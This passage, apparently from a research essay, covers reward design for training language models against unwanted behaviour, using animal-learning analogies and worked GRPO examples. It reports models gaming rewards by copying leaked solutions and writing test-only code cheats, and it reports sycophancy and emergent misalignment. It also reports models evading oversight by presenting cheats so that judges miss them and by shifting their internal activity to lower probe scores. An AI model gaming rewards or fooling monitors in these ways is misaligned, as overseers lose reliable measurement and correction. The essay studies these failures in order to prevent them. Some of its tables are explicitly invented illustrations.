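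This makes the animal work more useful as a source of experiments than of predictions. Some of those experiments would work better on models. Dunham had to compare each gerbil with its own past behavior, but researchers can copy a model, penalize only one copy and compare the two at every step of training.

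## What the evidence implies for reward design

Instead of penalizing a behavior, a developer who wants to make it rarer can reward a chosen alternative, fix the task so that the behavior no longer earns reward, or change the training prompts so that the model learns to do it only on request. These methods differ in how much they determine what the model does instead.

### Rewarding a chosen alternative

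In differential reinforcement, a trainer or therapist rewards one act and stops rewarding another. Sidman described children who injure themselves because it brings attention. A therapist using differential reinforcement would teach such a child to ask for attention. The therapist would then respond to the requests and stop responding to the injuries, so that the child has another way to get the same reward.

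The therapist can also punish the old act. In a 1966 review, Azrin and Holz found that punishment suppresses an act more when another act earns the same reward.

A different reward can also help. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014) trained rats to press a "seeking" lever until a "taking" lever appeared, after two minutes on average. One press on the taking lever delivered cocaine. Starting about a week before punishment, some rats could also get sucrose solution by poking their noses into a feeder. During punishment, a random half of the attempts ended in a foot shock instead of cocaine. The shock followed the seeking press for some rats and the taking press for others.

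Punishing the taking press reduced cocaine use less than punishing the seeking press when sucrose was unavailable, but just as much when it was available. Before the shocks, rats presented with the taking lever almost always chose cocaine. Once pressing that lever could bring a shock, they worked mostly for sucrose.

In a second experiment, rats had access to cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day for about two weeks before punishment began. Punishment alone worked less well on the six-hour rats, and sucrose removed that difference on average. But a minority of rats, more of them in the six-hour groups, kept pressing the seeking lever more than 100 times a session, and sucrose did not reduce their share. These rats worked for sucrose as much as the others did, so they had added sucrose without giving up cocaine. An increase in an alternative behavior is not enough to show that it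 has replaced the punished one.

The alternative also has to keep being rewarded, since Azevedo's rats returned to an old act when its replacement brought shocks. Teaching several alternatives might make the old behavior less likely to return, but the evidence is limited. *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior* reports that this approach reduced resurgence in a study of three adults with developmental disabilities, but that results varied in a follow-up with two people.

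In GRPO, a penalty and a reward for an alternative have different effects on the remaining answers. Suppose a group of eight answers, all of which would earn 0 without the penalty or reward, contains four unwanted answers, one good alternative and three useless answers. The table gives each answer's advantage, not divided by the standard deviation.

| Scoring | Unwanted answer | Good alternative | Useless answer |
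|---|---|---|---|
| One-point penalty for unwanted answers | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-point reward for the good alternative | −0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| Both | −0.625 | 1.375 | 0.375 |

The penalty alone reinforces a useless answer as strongly as a good one. The reward alone favors the good answer but hardly makes the unwanted ones less likely. Even with both, useless answers become more likely, because the penalties still outweigh the rewards in the group average. To prevent this, the total reward for good alternatives must at least equal the total penalties, which here would mean a reward of 4 points. This becomes easier as the unwanted behavior gets rarer.

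### From refusals to safe, useful answers

OpenAI made a change of this kind in 2025. It had trained its earlier models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal is a replacement behavior, but it doesn't help someone with an innocent reason for asking. Whether a model refused also depended on how the request sounded. The model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework composition electrically when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

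*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method. One reward model scores an answer's helpfulness and another scores its safety, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The scores below are invented.

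| Answer to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly unsafe instructions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the developer instead subtracted 0.5 for a violation, the full instructions would still earn 0.5, more than a bare refusal. Multiplying prevents this for clear violations. A partly unsafe answer can still score higher than a bare refusal, so the method relies on the model learning to write something better than a bare refusal. OpenAI therefore first trained the model to imitate examples of full answers, limited answers and refusals with alternatives.

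The researchers trained two models that differed only in the safety method and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although the researchers think the additional failures were mostly minor. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain occurred because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

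Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy compared the two models on prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. GPT-5, which used the new method, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. However, those two models differ in many other ways.

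These results favor rewarding a good alternative over rewarding refusal alone, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the new reward and how much from the new examples. The method needs reliable scores for both helpfulness and safety, and a model can learn to exploit either score. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal but steering the model towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

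### Removing the payoff

A developer can put a reward hack through something like extinction by repairing the task so that the hack no longer pays.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to do this while training Qwen models to work as agents. In one of their environments, CodeWorld, the model adds a complete feature to existing software. Copies of the finished code remained on the computer in build folders, installed packages and caches, and the model sometimes found and copied them. In one early run it did so in 12.33 percent of all attempts and 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward.

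Together, these figures show how well the leaks paid. The chance of a reward was higher with a leak than without one by a factor of

(0.4284 / 0.1233) ÷ (0.5716 / 0.8767) ≈ 5.3.

Training would therefore have encouraged the model to look for the leftover copies. The researchers deleted them, along with the version history that revealed solutions to other tasks. They also protected the test files so that a model's edits could not change its score.

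After such a repair, a search for leaked code finds nothing, so the model is rewarded only for its own work. Disguising the search does not help either, because the repair does not depend on a detector. But a model that searches, finds nothing and then solves the task honestly still earns the full reward, so training may never remove the habit of searching. Like a rat's extinguished behavior, searching could become common again wherever it is rewarded. The 12.33 percent figure dates from before the repairs, so it measures the size of the problem but not how well the repairs worked.

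In the experiments on biographies and Countdown-Code, fixing the source of the behavior also worked better than penalizing it. Khalifa and colleagues point out that cleaning the imitation data requires an exact test of correctness, but only once, whereas a penalty requires a detector throughout training.

The main difficulty is finding the leaks. Removing one can also leave the model with no way to succeed. When Zhang and colleagues screened their CodeWorld tasks, a model failed all eight attempts on 83 percent of them, so GRPO would provide no training signal on those tasks, at least at first.

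### Permitting the behavior during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions rather than the reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behavior to each training prompt, then tested the models without it. For example, they trained a model on programming answers that worked only for the visible test, using prompts that asked for such answers. Because the prompt already calls for the bad answers, training puts less pressure on the model to change its default behavior.

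They also sketch a formula for the effect. Let D be the untrained model's rate of the behavior with an ordinary prompt, E its rate when the prompt requests the behavior, and T the rate in the training examples. After training with the request, the rate with an ordinary prompt should be about

D + k(T − E),

where k is the fraction of the change that carries over from one kind of prompt to the other.

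Suppose D is 5 percent, T is 90 percent and k is 1. Training with ordinary prompts would raise the rate to 90 percent. If the request alone produces the behavior 80 percent of the time, training with it adds only 10 points, for a final rate of 15 percent. A request that produces it only 20 percent of the time would leave the final rate at 75 percent. Requests that produce the behavior more often before training should therefore work better. This held in four of the five cases tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the requests produced the behavior in the untrained model.

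The method worked, to varying degrees, in four settings:

- On programming problems, two of the four requests produced a model that solved more problems than the untrained one, even though every training answer was a cheat.
- On restaurant reviews, the model had to predict ratings from data in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. The best request recovered most of the accuracy lost by learning that false pattern.
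- On mathematics questions, most prompts asserting that the user was right made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later, usually with a small loss of accuracy.
- On replies to online posts, four of the five requests for rudeness reduced harassment when the researchers later used ordinary prompts.

The wording can matter a great deal. On the mathematics questions, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. The method can also block a trait the developer wants. In a small test where the training answers were both playful and empathetic, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

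Wichers and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer has to know the unwanted behavior in advance, and that the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to.

Inoculation deliberately ties a behavior to a cue, and similar cues may bring the behavior back. *Conditional misalignment* tested this on GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The model seemed much less misaligned under standard evaluation, but it misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a benign one. The nearest animal parallel is renewal, in which a suppressed act returns in a different chamber.

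All the experiments by Wichers and colleagues used imitation training. Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation during reinforcement learning on their puzzle task, and the model almost never cheated once they removed the request to cheat. But honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with penalties it kept improving. Honest performance probably suffered because a model told to cheat produces fewer honest solutions for training to reinforce. To avoid this, Wichers and colleagues suggest sampling answers with the ordinary prompt and adding the request only when updating the model.

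*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) says the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but notes that Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. How the developer presents the permission may also matter. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) asks the model to cheat whenever it can, because this helps the developers find weaknesses in their tasks. The same paper found that training on synthetic documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking.

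### Setting a penalty

If a behavior still earns reward after every repair to the reward design, a penalty may be the best remaining option. The penalty has to be large enough that the behavior earns less reward than an honest attempt, even on problems the model rarely solves.

Zhang and colleagues found that a small penalty did not prevent training from collapsing on simulated office tasks. Before they added it, malformed tool calls, which the software could not carry out, had spread until training collapsed. The grader had been too lenient, giving one attempt full marks despite 90 rejected calls. The researchers went back to an earlier version of the model and deducted 0.1 points for each malformed call, with a minimum score of zero. Training collapsed again after 76 steps. Ten errors cancelled a full reward, so an attempt with 90 errors scored no worse than one with ten.

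Next they shortened the attempts, and training lasted 57 steps. Finally, they ended an attempt at the first malformed call and gave it zero reward, and training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. The last version kept the earlier repairs, so the larger penalty may not be the only reason for the stability.

Punishment was less effective in animals, such as Azrin's pigeons, when it started mild and was gradually increased. No experiment described here tests whether raising a small penalty has the same effect on language models, but the Countdown-Code calculation is a reason to expect trouble, since training can still reinforce the unwanted answer when the penalty is too small.

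The model also has to produce some good answers for training to reinforce. Easier problems or a short period of imitation can help it do so. On their feature-development tasks, Zhang and colleagues instead reserved a quarter of the attempts for tasks the model had never solved and used the rest on tasks it had solved, favoring those with a success rate of about 25 percent. After 25 steps, the model passed 42.9 percent of the tests on a separate benchmark, compared with 39.8 percent when they sampled tasks uniformly. That difference could be due to chance, and the model solved more new tasks with uniform sampling (33 against 15).

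The detector is often the weakest part of a penalty system. Wong and colleagues compared the cheats in runs with and without a judge's penalties, and found that better-presented cheats were one substitute for plain ones. An explanation followed the code in 5 percent of cheats without the penalties and 29 percent with them. The share that printed labeled test results rose from 5 to 21 percent. The judge made slightly more mistakes when either feature was present, although the correlations were very weak.

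A second judge may not reveal the problem. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge that set the penalties fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three judges that played no part in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same answers. With probes, the model first used cheats that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. Discarding the flagged answers prevented this shift, but the model still cheated.

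### A plan for one unwanted behavior

Consider a medical chatbot that agrees when patients guess wrongly about their illness. Suppose a judge model gives 1 point for the right diagnosis and, because of a bias the developer can't fully correct, 0.5 points for agreeing with a wrong guess. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Measure the alternatives.** Before training, sample eight answers to each of 400 questions that contain a wrong guess. Sort them into agreement, explained correction, vague hedging, referral to a doctor without an answer, and anything else. With 3,200 independent answers, there is about a 96 percent chance of seeing a response that occurs once in 1,000. Include questions with correct guesses too, to catch a model that learns to contradict everyone. Count praise separately, because Wichers and colleagues found that a model can stop praising users and still agree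 with their mistakes.
2. **Check for good samples.** If explained corrections make up 5 percent of answers, only about a third of groups of eight will contain one. At 20 percent, 83 percent of groups will. If they are too rare, train the model on some good examples first.
3. **Set the penalty.** Let q be the chance that an honest attempt is right, and suppose the detector is right 90 percent of the time on every kind of answer. Agreement then earns less than an honest attempt if the penalty exceeds (0.5 − q)/0.8. Even for a question the model never gets right, this is only 0.625, so a penalty of 0.75 is enough on average.
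4. **Train several copies.** Train one copy without the penalty, one with it, and one with the penalty and an additional reward for explained corrections. Give them the same questions in the same order, and repeat each version several times with different orders.
5. **Track every category.** Every 20 steps, sort the answers to a fixed set of new questions. Have people check a sample, since judges can become less accurate as the model changes.
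6. **Test whether the change lasts.** Continue training without the penalty, and try the model in settings that the training did not cover.

The next table gives invented results for questions with a wrong guess, as percentages of answers.

| Response | Before training | Step 200, no penalty | Step 200, penalty | Effect of the penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the patient | 30 | 60 | 10 | −50 |
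| Corrects the mistake and explains | 40 | 25 | 35 | +10 |
| Hedges | 20 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Refers the patient without answering | 10 | 5 | 35 | +30 |

Comparison with the unpenalized run shows that the penalty increased both corrections and hedging. A developer who compared the penalized model only with its starting point would conclude that corrections had declined and hedging had not changed. Relative to the unpenalized run, referrals were the main substitute for agreement, accounting for 30 of the 50 points by which it fell.

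Whether that is acceptable depends on the questions, since some patients do need to see a doctor. If most of the referrals were unnecessary, penalizing them too could make the model hedge more. The copy with the additional reward for explained corrections would show whether that reward could produce more of them instead.
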